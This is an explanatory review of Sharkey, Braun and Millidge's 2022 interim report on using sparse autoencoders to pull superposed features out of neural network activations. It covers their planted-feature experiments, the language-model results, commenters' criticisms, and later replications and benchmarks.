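# Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's 2022 interim report on sparse autoencoders for superposition

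## The problem of superposition and the method the report tested

*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* is an interim report on how to interpret the internals of neural networks. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who then worked at the London AI safety company Conjecture, posted it in mid-December 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. They built artificial data out of known directions and found that a network with one hidden layer and a penalty on its hidden activity recovered those directions almost completely. When they applied the same method to a small language model, the results looked so different from those on the artificial data that they could not tell whether it had worked.

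Sharkey, Braun and Millidge described the post as "preliminary and incomplete results" and published no code with it. They wrote that they posted early so that other researchers could start extracting features as soon as possible.

### Features and superposition

When a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations, one per artificial neuron. The activations of a layer with n neurons form a point in an n-dimensional activation space. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, want to translate that point into properties of the input, such as that the text is in French or that the last word is a surname. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes the translation harder than it would be if every neuron were monosemantic,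 meaning that it stood for one property.

A widely accepted explanation is superposition, in which properties correspond to directions in activation space, called features, and the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions. An n-dimensional space can contain only n directions at right angles to one another, so some features must overlap.

Two dimensions are enough to see the problem. Take a layer with two neurons and three features, spaced 120 degrees apart like the points of a three-pointed star:

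f₁ = (0, 1)  f₂ = (0.87, −0.5)  f₃ = (−0.87, −0.5)

If only the first property is present, at strength 1, the activations are (0, 1). If only the second is present, they are (0.87, −0.5). Two of the three properties affect the first neuron's value and all three affect the second's, so nobody could tell which property is present from either neuron alone.

Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions along which data vary most, cannot recover the three spokes. It returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions, always at right angles, so here it gives at most two perpendicular axes. If the three features are independent, equally common and equally strong, the data also vary by the same amount in every direction, so the choice of axes is arbitrary.

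Sparsity can make the features recoverable. If at most one of the three properties is present at a time, every data point lies on one of three rays from the origin, and a scatter plot shows the feature directions. If two are present, the points spread over the whole plane, but each point still has only one description as a sum of two features with positive strengths. If all three are present, the activations no longer determine the strengths. The three vectors add up to zero, so strengths of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) produce identical activations. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so several features can be active at once and still be told apart.

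Dictionary learning, also called sparse coding, looks for a set of directions such that each data vector is a weighted sum of only a few of them. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied it to photographs of natural scenes and obtained small oriented edge detectors, much like the response patterns of simple cells in the visual cortex. In 2021, Zeyu Yun, Olshausen and colleagues applied it to the internal states of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

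*Toy Models of Superposition*, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published in September 2022, prompted the Conjecture work. They trained tiny networks on sparse artificial features and watched superposition arise. They also listed three strategies for dealing with it: building models that have no superposition, finding an overcomplete set of features (more directions than dimensions) in an ordinary trained model, or combining the two by changing the model just enough to make the features easier to find. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried the second strategy, and Anthropic's team used the same approach in 2023.

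### The sparse autoencoder

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), one of the simplest and most scalable of the many dictionary learning algorithms. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder must do so while keeping few of its hidden units active.

The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

where W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a vector of learned biases, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of W measures how far x points in some direction. A negative bias works as a threshold, so that a weak match, of the kind that overlapping features produce, comes out as zero. The result c is a list of coefficients, none of them negative.

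The decoder then forms the reconstruction Dc, which is the sum of the columns of the matrix D, weighted by the entries of c. Each column is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. The method is attractive because the number of columns, called the dictionary size, can be larger than the number of dimensions in x.

Training adjusts W, b and D to make the following loss small, averaged over the data:

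‖x − Dc‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is α times the sum of the absolute values in c, where α is a constant that the experimenter chooses. Neither term includes the features that generated the data.

An L1 penalty pushes every coefficient towards zero with the same force, however small the coefficient already is, so those that contribute little to the reconstruction reach zero. It also shrinks the coefficients that should stay. Suppose an SAE with a single feature has to reconstruct the number 2 and α is 1. The loss (2 − c)² + c is lowest at c = 1.5, which undershoots the target of 2. Sharkey raised this problem in a later comment under the post, and also regretted that the implementation divided the penalty by the dictionary size. If the number of underlying features stays fixed, a larger dictionary needs more pressure towards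 sparsity, and the division made good settings harder to find.

The columns of D must have length one because the penalty applies to c but not to D. Otherwise, training could double the length of every column and halve every coefficient, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Repeating this would bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without reducing the number of active hidden units. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, had the same problem with a penalty on squared activity and solved it by penalizing the weights too.

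### Why good reconstruction is not enough

An SAE can reconstruct its input perfectly with the wrong dictionary. In the star example, a dictionary with four columns pointing up, down, left and right can produce any point in the plane as a sum with nonnegative coefficients. The reconstruction error is then zero, even though the dictionary does not contain f₂ or f₃.

The L1 penalty can favor the true dictionary over the four-way one, at least when features appear one at a time. When f₂ is active alone at strength 1, the penalty is 1 with the true dictionary and 0.87 + 0.5 = 1.37 with the four-way one. But when f₁ and f₂ appear together at strengths 0.4 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.6 with the true dictionary and about 0.47 with the four-way one, because the two features partly cancel. Which dictionary has the lower penalty over a whole dataset depends on how often such overlaps occur and how strongly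 the features interfere.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported "slight surprise" at the outcome, because they had thought it plausible that the SAE would learn features that reconstructed the data well but matched the true features badly. The outcome had not been obvious to a couple of other researchers working on the problem either. Artificial data can show whether an SAE has recovered the true features because those features are known in advance. In real networks they are not known, and the usual quality scores are a poor substitute. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that those scores were broadly similar for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights.

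### What theory guarantees

Conjecture's authors pointed to two theoretical results in support of their finding. Neither quite covers it.

The first is in chapter 3 of a textbook by John Wright and Yi Ma on high-dimensional data. Suppose x = Dc exactly, where D is known, has unit-length columns and has more columns than rows. Many values of c satisfy the equation. Wright and Ma prove that the one with the smallest L1 norm is the true c, provided that the true c is sparse enough. The required sparsity depends on μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two columns (0 for columns at right angles, 1 for parallel ones). The simplest version of the theorem holds for up to 1/(2μ) active features.

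This limit is strict. In the star, μ is 0.5, so the guarantee covers one active feature. Conjecture's artificial data had 512 features in 256 dimensions. For that many random directions, the book's rule of thumb gives a μ of about 0.27, so the guarantee still covers only one active feature, while the data had about five on average. Stronger results later in the chapter consider larger groups of columns instead of the single worst pair. For random Gaussian directions, one such bound requires roughly 8k·ln(N/k) + 12k dimensions when k out of N features are active. For five out of 512, that is about 245 dimensions, just under the 256 available.

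More importantly, Wright and Ma's theorem assumes a known dictionary, while an SAE has to learn D, a harder, non-convex problem that the book treats separately. The SAE also accepts some reconstruction error and computes c in one pass through a ReLU, without solving an optimisation problem for each input. The proof gives a reason to expect that sparse coefficients can be recovered once the right dictionary is known, but not a reason to expect that training will find that dictionary.

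Whittington and colleagues start from data in which the mixing directions are unknown, which is closer to the SAE's task. They proved that in a linear network, nonnegative activity and low energy (a small average squared activity) together make each neuron respond to at most one underlying factor. A neuron that mixes factors uses more energy because it needs a higher baseline to keep its activity from going below zero. Suppose two independent factors each range from −1 to 1. A neuron that carries one of them needs a baseline of 1. A neuron that carries 0.8 of the first minus 0.6 of the second has the same variance but can dip to −1.4, so it needs a baseline of 1.4.

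The theorem depends on strong assumptions, however. The factors must be independent, the data must mix them along orthogonal directions, the total size of the read-out weights must be fixed, and there can be no more factors than dimensions. The last condition rules out superposition. A corrigendum in the current version adds that the activity must be a linear function of the factors. Without this condition the theorem is false. In the counterexample, four ReLU neurons in two opposite pairs, each mixing both factors, use half the energy of the best linear solution. The encoder of an SAE is a ReLU layer, so the proof does not apply to it. For nonlinear networks, Whittington and colleagues report only simulations.

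Conjecture's summary of the paper is also slightly inaccurate. It lists the constraints that lead to recovery as "including sparsity and non-negativity". It is right about nonnegativity, but Whittington and colleagues found that a sparsity penalty failed to separate the factors, and they attribute the benefit of ReLUs to nonnegativity alone. However, their factors were always present, so this was not a fair test of a method built for features that are mostly absent. A sparsity penalty did work when they switched to data with six categories, only one of which was present at a time. Conjecture's planted features, each missing from most data vectors, are probably closer to that case.

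Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later developed a theory for superposed features in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. Their SAE is simpler than Conjecture's, with one set of weights shared by the encoder and decoder, no bias and no L1 penalty. They assume that features are independent, that each is absent with probability S, and that the cosine between any two feature directions is zero or negative. As S approaches 1, so that features almost never occur together, the best SAE recovers the true coefficients exactly. If the hidden layer has as many units as there are features, this solution is also unique up to reordering. Random directions like Conjecture's don't meet the cosine condition, because about half of all pairs have a positive cosine.

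Recovery fails when the data is less sparse. In one of their examples, two of three features point in opposite directions, and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0) when the true strengths are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), even though the reconstruction is perfect. In another, which uses the same star as above, it returns (0.3, 0, 0) when the true strengths are (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). No method could have found the original strengths there, but the encoder also misses the sparser equivalent, (0.4, 0.2, 0).

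Cui and colleagues also offer a closed-form solution for this less sparse case, in which a dictionary made of the true directions minimises the loss if those directions form opposite pairs or polygons. This cannot hold for the star once the hidden layer has four units, because the up-down-left-right dictionary brings the same loss to zero and the true directions do not. Their loss has no L1 term to penalise that dictionary.

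Cui and colleagues require correct coefficients for full recovery, whereas Sharkey, Braun and Millidge scored only the directions in the dictionary. In both failed examples, the directions are correct and only the coefficients are wrong, so each would have received a perfect score on Conjecture's measure.

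## Experiments with planted features

### The artificial data

Conjecture's team wanted data that resembled neural activations but came from directions they already knew. For these planted features, they drew 512 random unit vectors in a 256-dimensional space and kept them fixed. Each data vector was a weighted sum of about five features on average. The autoencoder received only the sums, about 15 million of them.

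Sharkey, Braun and Millidge activated each feature at random with its own probability. They chose these probabilities to imitate two properties they expected of real data. To make features correlate, they drew 512 numbers from a joint normal distribution with a random covariance matrix and converted each number to its percentile, a value between 0 and 1. To make some features more common than others, they shrank these values exponentially with the feature's position in the list. They then rescaled the probabilities so that about five features were active on average, and drew each active feature's strength uniformly between 0 and 1.

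The correlations between features were much weaker than this procedure suggests. A commenter pointed out, and Sharkey agreed, that it correlates only the probabilities, because each feature is then turned on or off independently. When the probabilities are this low, that independent randomness accounts for almost all the variation in activity. If two features are each active 1% of the time, and their probabilities vary between 0 and 2%, the correlation between their activity is at most about 0.01.

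### Mean max cosine similarity

The team scored each dictionary by its mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) with the planted features. For planted features f₁ to f_N and learned features d₁ to d_J,

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

The cosine similarity is signed, so a learned feature that points in the opposite direction to a planted one scores −1. An SAE can learn the features in any order, so taking the maximum matches each planted feature with the closest learned feature.

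In the earlier example of the three-pointed star, the features are f₁ = (0, 1), f₂ = (0.87, −0.5) and f₃ = (−0.87, −0.5). If an SAE has learned the directions up, right and down, the best match for f₁ is up, with a cosine of 1. The best match for f₂ is right, with 0.87, and for f₃ it is down, with 0.5. The MMCS is (1 + 0.87 + 0.5)/3 = 0.79. Adding a fourth column that points left raises it to 0.91, although two of the three features still have no exact match. A high MMCS is easy to get in two dimensions, because four columns are enough to put one near every direction. In 256 dimensions, 512 random directions would score only about 0.19.

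Because MMCS is an average, very different outcomes can produce the same score. An MMCS of 0.6 could mean that every planted feature has a best match of 0.6, in which case the dictionary contains none of them. It could also mean that 256 of the 512 features have a perfect match and the rest score 0.2, roughly the level of chance. Tom Lieberum, commenting on behalf of his team, asked for histograms of the individual similarities for this reason. The ambiguity makes middling scores hard to interpret, but it hardly affects the main result, since an average close to 1 leaves little room for bad matches.

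MMCS is also unaffected by any learned direction that is not the best match for some planted feature, so a dictionary can contain duplicates, or directions that match no planted feature, without lowering its score. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge acknowledged the problem with duplicates and planned to look for a better measure.

### What the autoencoder recovered

With a dictionary size of 512, the SAE recovered the planted features almost completely for L1 coefficients between about 0.03 and 0.3. If the coefficient was too low, the SAE could still reconstruct the data well, but with the wrong directions. If it was too high, too few hidden units activated.

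The team then fixed the coefficient at 0.1 and varied the dictionary size. Dictionaries between one and eight times the true size recovered nearly all the features, and the score fell only slowly as the dictionary grew. This was encouraging for work on real networks, where nobody knows the number of features, because a researcher could choose too large a dictionary and the main drawback would be extra computation.

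An appendix describes a test of denoising autoencoders, which receive an input with random noise added and must reproduce the clean version. These also recovered the planted features. A little noise hardly changed the range of workable L1 coefficients, which the team had hoped it would widen. The noise level needed finer tuning than the L1 coefficient, and the scores were usually very slightly worse, so the team dropped the idea. This test used easier data, in which all features were equally common and uncorrelated.

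In June 2023, Logan Riggs and Hoagy Cunningham repeated the experiments on artificial data, reproduced the main plots and released their own code, since Conjecture's was proprietary. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai also replicated the work.

### Two side effects of the L1 term

Conjecture's plots of MMCS against dictionary size and L1 coefficient showed a diagonal band, with larger dictionaries seeming to need larger coefficients. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, found this odd. He argued that adding useless entries to a dictionary should not change the point at which the penalty becomes too strong, unless the code divided the loss by the number of dimensions.

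Conjecture's code averaged the hidden activations instead of summing them, so the penalty was α‖c‖₁/J for a dictionary of size J. Going from 512 to 4,096 columns cut the penalty to an eighth, and the coefficient had to rise eightfold to compensate. This gives a straight diagonal when dictionary size and L1 coefficient are plotted on logarithmic axes. Sharkey confirmed the averaging in his reply and at first defended it as practical. During the 2023 replications, Robert Huben showed that the diagonals followed a constant ratio of dictionary size to L1 coefficient. When the replicators removed the division, the lines became vertical, and one coefficient worked for a wide range of dictionary sizes. The coefficient range of 0.03 to 0.3 therefore applies only to a dictionary of 512 columns with Conjecture's averaged penalty.

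The other side effect is shrinkage, which turned a strength of 2 into 1.5 in the earlier example. In general, the value of c that minimises (a − c)² + αc is a − α/2, or zero if that is negative, so weak coefficients lose the largest share of their value. With α = 1, a strength of 1 shrinks to 0.5 and a strength of 0.5 shrinks to zero.

MMCS cannot detect any of this, because it compares only directions. An SAE that halved every strength could still score a perfect 1.

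Bal (2026) measured the shrinkage directly in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. Bal trained a tiny network to compress 32 sparse features into 8 dimensions. It represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal then trained SAEs on the network's hidden layer, froze the choice of active units for each input, and re-optimised only their strengths. For an L1-trained SAE, the strengths rose by 22.5% on average and 91% of the squared reconstruction error disappeared. For a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty and keeps only the k largest hidden activations, the average strength barely changed.

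### Objections to the data

Commenters most often complained that the data contained only twice as many features as dimensions. Steiner thought this was too few, and Lieberum called the ratio very favourable. Lieberum expected a network with so few features per dimension to store them mostly in opposite pairs, though he became less sure of this because Conjecture had chosen its directions at random. Sharkey agreed that real networks probably have much stronger interference between features, and thought this probably explained a lot of the mismatch with the language model.

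Ryan Greenblatt asked why all the features had the same scale. Sharkey replied that there was no principled reason and suggested making some features systematically weaker than others. Greenblatt also asked why the team had placed the features by hand instead of training a small network to put them into superposition, as Elhage and colleagues had done. Sharkey answered that a trained network spreads its features roughly as far apart as possible, and that random directions in 256 dimensions are spread out nearly as well without the need to train another large matrix. He later became less confident in this and wrote that the data might have lost some "naturalness".

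Another commenter proposed running the method on data that clearly lack a large set of sparse features, such as random points in a square, to see whether it would find some anyway. Sharkey said he would be curious to see the results. I think this may be the most useful control, because planted data can show only whether an SAE finds features that exist.

### Tests on harder data

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) named Conjecture's experiment among those that made recovery too easy by planting only about two features per dimension. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave four newer kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active units. They measured how well each feature was recovered using Conjecture's similarity measure.

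When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost no features; one matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues then varied how often each feature appeared, from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. The TopK SAE now recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Every type explained about 71% of the variance. Crowding alone therefore does not make recovery impossible, but it allows a wrong dictionary to reconstruct the data fairly well.

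None of those four SAEs used Conjecture's plain design. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) did test a ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty, on 256 features in 64 dimensions. About eight features were active at a time in the basic version, and fewer in versions where some features could appear only alongside a "parent" feature. None of 200 training runs recovered the full set. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the best match for the median planted feature was only about 0.5 to 0.7, and the hidden layer was 10 to 28 times more active than the true features. Training for twice as long changed almost nothing. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure also failed.

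There were only four features per dimension here, so that ratio cannot be the whole explanation. The number of features active at once may matter more. Conjecture's data had about 2 active features per 100 dimensions, compared with 12 or 13 in Plascencia's basic version and 20 in Korznikov and colleagues' data.

Plascencia's penalties may also have been too weak. In Bal's small experiment, L1-trained SAEs recovered 15% of the well-represented features at the weakest penalty and 77% at the strongest, which shrinks a lone coefficient by 0.05. Plascencia's strongest penalty shrinks one by 0.01, and the strengths in those runs are about three times as large. But the matches in Plascencia's runs began to worsen before the penalty reached its strongest level, so a stronger one might not have helped.

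Setting the sparsity wrong can make a dictionary mix features together even without superposition. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 50 features at right angles in 100 dimensions. The features' activity was correlated, and 11 were active on average. Their SAE let them set the average number of active units. With 11 active units, it learned the true features exactly. With 18, it learned many of them but mixed others together. With 5, every learned direction was a mixture.

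The SAE mixes features because this lowers the error. Suppose two features are at right angles and the SAE may use only one unit per input. When both features are present at strength 1, a column that points along the first leaves a squared error of 1. Tilting the column towards the second by 0.1 radians, about six degrees, cuts that error to 0.80. When the first feature appears alone, the tilt adds 0.01 to the error. The tilt therefore lowers the average error if the two features appear together more than about once for every 20 times the first appears alone.

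Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in their larger experiment. With 5 active units, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. In a smaller test with five features in 20 dimensions, they started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it 1.8 active units instead of the correct 2, and training moved it away from that solution. Conjecture's features were so weakly correlated that its experiment could hardly have revealed this problem.

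Two SAEs can also learn similar directions that match no planted feature. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted Conjecture's recipe, again with 512 features in 256 dimensions, and trained pairs of TopK SAEs with 36 active units. The more closely a direction in one SAE matched a direction in the other, the more closely it tended to match a planted feature (a correlation of 0.625). But each SAE also shared between about 5 and 15 directions with the other that resembled no planted feature. Marks and colleagues state that 36 features were active in each data vector, but the procedure they describe selects one group of features and then only three features from it. If the data followed that procedure, the SAEs had twelve times as many active units as there were active features, which might account for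 the spurious directions.

### What planted data can show

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, combined many of these difficulties in a standard test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The features have very unequal frequencies, correlations, and hierarchies in which a specific feature can appear only with a more general one. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 columns, so it cannot contain every feature. They chose this size because they believe SAEs for language models are always too small as well.

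None of the five SAE types tested in *SynthSAEBench* came close to recovering the planted features perfectly. The benchmark treated each hidden unit as a detector for its closest planted feature and computed an F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. The best SAE reached about 0.88. Simple linear classifiers trained on the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information needed to detect those features was available. *SynthSAEBench* also compares directions, but it pairs each learned feature with a different planted one, so that one learned feature can't count as the match for several planted ones. On this measure the average cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

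Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement, because an SAE that fails on data where each feature is a single direction by design is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is weaker evidence, since it shows only that a method works on data of the assumed form. Real features may not all be single directions, and nobody knows how many there are or how strongly they correlate.

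Failure on artificial data is not conclusive either, because such data can be harder than real data in some respects. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the benchmark's features overlap more than trillions of features would in a modern large model. They consider this much overlap realistic for a model of about two billion parameters, if it has a billion features.

### Matched units that never activate

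A hidden unit can have the correct decoder direction and still fail to detect its feature, because the encoder determines when the unit activates. Bal tested this by giving SAEs inputs that contained only one feature and checking whether the matching unit activated. In a TopK SAE with four active units, all 22 well-represented features had a match of at least 0.90, but two of the matching units never activated for their feature, even though their matches were above 0.999.

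In a deliberately poor SAE with 13 active units, 17 of the 22 matching units stayed silent. Bal's abstract describes these as features that had passed the 0.90 threshold, but that does not fit the paper's other figures, which show that only about one feature in nine passed it with that setting. After retraining, 18 features passed and 3 of their units were silent. These rates are rough because there were so few features and training runs.

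The two units in the better SAE were silent because the tiny network had stored some features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one column for each pair. Since hidden activations cannot be negative, each unit responded to one feature in its pair and stayed at zero for the other. Bal's matching ignores the sign of the cosine, so it counted each column as a near-perfect match for both features. MMCS keeps the sign and would not have produced this error, but it also measures only the decoder.

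Conjecture's data could not have produced opposite pairs, because the lowest cosine between any two of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions is only about −0.27. The pairs appeared in Bal's experiment because a network had learned its own arrangement of features. Greenblatt had suggested that Conjecture try this approach.

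## Experiments on language models, where the true features are unknown

The true features of a real network are unknown, so researchers can't choose the L1 coefficient and dictionary size by measuring MMCS against them. They can't rely on low reconstruction error either, as the experiments on artificial data had shown.

Conjecture's team therefore looked for other quantities that would indicate the right settings. They proposed three, hoping that if one was misleading on real data, the others would still work.

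### Three substitutes for a known answer

The number of dead neurons was one indicator of whether the dictionary size and L1 coefficient were well chosen. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input receives no gradient, so it usually stays dead. When an SAE has fewer units than there are features, every unit is useful, but surplus units bring little benefit and the L1 penalty tends to push their outputs to zero. On the artificial data, dead neurons almost never appeared in dictionaries no larger than the number of true features. They appeared when the dictionary was too large or the coefficient too high. The largest dictionary and coefficient that together gave no dead neurons fell within the range where recovery was best.

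The team also looked for flat regions in the losses, which they called loss stickiness. As they raised the L1 coefficient, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant for a while and then jumped. The L1 loss had a similar plateau before it fell to zero, when no unit activated. Where the two plateaus overlapped, the SAE had recovered the planted features. To also compare dictionary sizes, the team took the logarithm of each loss, put both on a common scale and added them. The combined plot showed when the coefficient was too high but was a poor guide to dictionary size. Charlie Steiner called it "cursed" in the comments, and Sharkey agreed that it would be better to look at each loss separately.

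The last substitute was agreement between dictionaries. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reasoned that there are many incorrect dictionaries but only one correct one, so SAEs that find the same directions have probably found the true ones. They trained SAEs of several sizes and compared their dictionaries using the MMCS, with the smaller dictionary in place of the planted features. If the smaller dictionary is the right size, each of its columns should have a near-perfect match in any larger one. If it is too small, they expected its columns to be mixtures of features, which would match less well. If it is too large, it contains dead neurons, whose directions match nothing in particular. Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary is the right size, and they reported that it did.

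Robert Huben read the same plot differently. The highest agreement he could see was for a dictionary half the right size, at a coefficient of 0.18. He suggested that a small dictionary learns the most frequent features, one per column, rather than mixtures. A column halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a dictionary of such mixtures would score about 0.71 against the true features, while a dictionary that contained the 256 most common of 512 features would score 1. Conjecture's post mentions, in brackets, that a small dictionary might learn only the most common features, but still predicts low agreement in that case.

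Later work largely supports Huben's guess. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that a dictionary with m columns, too few to hold every feature, still approximately contains each feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. The proof assumes a suitable sparsity setting, near-optimal training and no feature that always accompanies another.

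They also trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 columns on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the columns in the 4,096-column dictionaries had a match in all five larger dictionaries, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. More common features were more likely to have such matches. Some columns in small dictionaries mixed several features. One responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise, which had separate columns in the largest dictionary. So high agreement can show that features are reproducible, but not that the dictionary is large enough to hold them all.

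### The 31-million-parameter model

For the test on real data, Conjecture's team trained a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters on Wikipedia text. Its residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to, had 256 dimensions. They trained the SAEs on about 15 million vectors of MLP activations, the values in the hidden layer of a feedforward block. If the artificial data were a good model of real activations, the three substitutes should have behaved similarly on both.

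In the second layer, which the team considered roughly representative, even the largest dictionaries had no dead neurons. The combined loss fell sharply at about 1,000 columns and looked flat at around 32,000, but it had no clear peak. Agreement between dictionaries was low throughout, so SAEs of different sizes often learned quite different features.

The post's most widely noticed number, an estimate of over 100,000 features in the layer, came from the absence of dead neurons. On artificial data, dead neurons appeared once the dictionary was larger than the number of features. If the same rule held here, the layer had more features than the largest dictionary had columns. The estimate would be a lower bound, and it works out to about 390 features for every dimension of the residual stream. The team told readers to take the result "with a very heavy pinch of salt", but did not think it absurd.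 A 256-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, and the model's vocabulary alone had about 50,000 entries.

The rule may fail on real data. One commenter pointed out that, without a very large number of data points, an SAE can use many sparse features to fit noise. Surplus units could then stay alive without representing anything. Sharkey replied that the reported losses came from the training data, and strongly suspected that there had been too few data points. A dictionary with 100,000 columns had only about 150 activation vectors per column. There was another hint of this in the first layer, which did have dead neurons at around 10,000 columns. The team thought that larger dictionaries might have developed them too with more training.

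Sharkey, Braun and Millidge also considered explanations other than undertraining. The dictionaries might still have been too small, or the artificial data might have had too few features per dimension or the wrong correlations and frequencies. The directions in the artificial data could also have negative components, whereas MLP activations are usually positive. Real activations might also contain noise that no dictionary can explain. A real feature might even be a spread of directions instead of a single one, which would be the most awkward case for the method. The team planned to change the artificial data step by step, for instance by adding noise or jittering the planted directions, until its plots resembled the real ones.

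The 100,000 figure made the method look very expensive. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge warned that extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training them, and wrote that building models without superposition looked "increasingly attractive". In a later comment, Sharkey called the language-model results "underwhelming" and regretted giving a specific number, because many people had read too much into it despite the caveats. Sharkey thought that omitting the number, or all the language-model results, could have avoided the misunderstanding.

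### Two smaller models

In *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (30 April 2023), Sharkey attributed the mismatch to "severely undertrained" SAEs. The team had repeated the test on a much smaller model, with a 16-dimensional residual stream and 64 neurons in each MLP. They had also made the artificial data harder, with eight features per dimension instead of two, and changed how quickly the features became rarer.

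The plots for real and artificial data now looked much more alike. The team estimated, "very, very tentatively", that the layer they studied had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which roughly 600 were easy to label. One of these responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". The estimate amounts to 32 to 64 features per dimension of the residual stream. This is far below the 390 implied by the earlier figure, but the two models are too different for a strict comparison.

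*Minor sparse coding update*, the slides behind the post, gives labels for a random sample of 31 features. Many have a clear theme, such as Greek letters or commas after numbers. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge marked six as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, and some of the others are doubtful, such as one for the word "parking" and the token "Im". They had not yet compared the features with single neurons or random directions, so the labels could not show how much the SAE improved on either.

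The update also does not establish that undertraining was the cause. The team changed both the language model and the artificial data, and either change could have brought the plots closer together.

Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs reproduced the main results in June 2023 on another six-layer transformer, with a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128 neurons in each MLP. They also plotted the similarity score of each learned feature separately, which Tom Lieberum had asked for under the original post. The scores had two peaks, one from features with nearly identical counterparts in larger dictionaries and one between about 0.25 and 0.4, which is what Huben got for random directions in a simulation. In a dictionary of 512 features, most had a near-identical counterpart. A dictionary of 2,048 had more such features than the smaller one, but most of its features had no near-identical counterpart,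 and many of those were never active.

Average agreement can therefore fall while the number of shared features rises. If 80% of 512 columns match perfectly and the rest score 0.3, the average is 0.86 and the dictionaries share about 410 features. If only 30% of 2,048 columns match perfectly and the rest still score 0.3, the average drops to 0.51, but the dictionaries share about 614 features. Conjecture's 2022 dictionaries could likewise have shared a group of reproducible features despite their low average agreement.

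Cunningham and Riggs had mixed evidence on whether the dictionaries were undertrained. The average similarity rose so slowly with further training that they could not tell whether the dictionaries would ever fully converge, but the number of features with a similarity above 0.9 increased significantly.

An experiment with far more data suggests that undertraining was at least a plausible cause. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. In one configuration, 2% of the features learned from 5 million vectors closely matched those learned from 500 million, compared with 29% of the features learned from 50 million. With 25 million vectors, reconstruction was already very close to that of the largest run. Conjecture's team had suspected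 the same pattern in their own SAEs, where the losses had roughly converged but the features perhaps had not.

### Different seeds, different features

More training does not remove all the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which determines the initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

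Two SAEs trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 columns each, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 columns each, shared 42%. Larger SAEs overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Many features that appeared in only one SAE were still easy to interpret, so a single training run misses some meaningful features.

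Perhaps the network has far more features than the SAE has columns, and each run finds a random selection of them. The Pythia results rule out the simplest version of this idea. If every feature had a 42% chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1% of one SAE's features would be missing from all eight other SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% were missing, so some features must be much easier to find again than others.

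Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, directly measured how often features reappear across training runs, using 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The share of these unstable features fell with more training but levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training vectors. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

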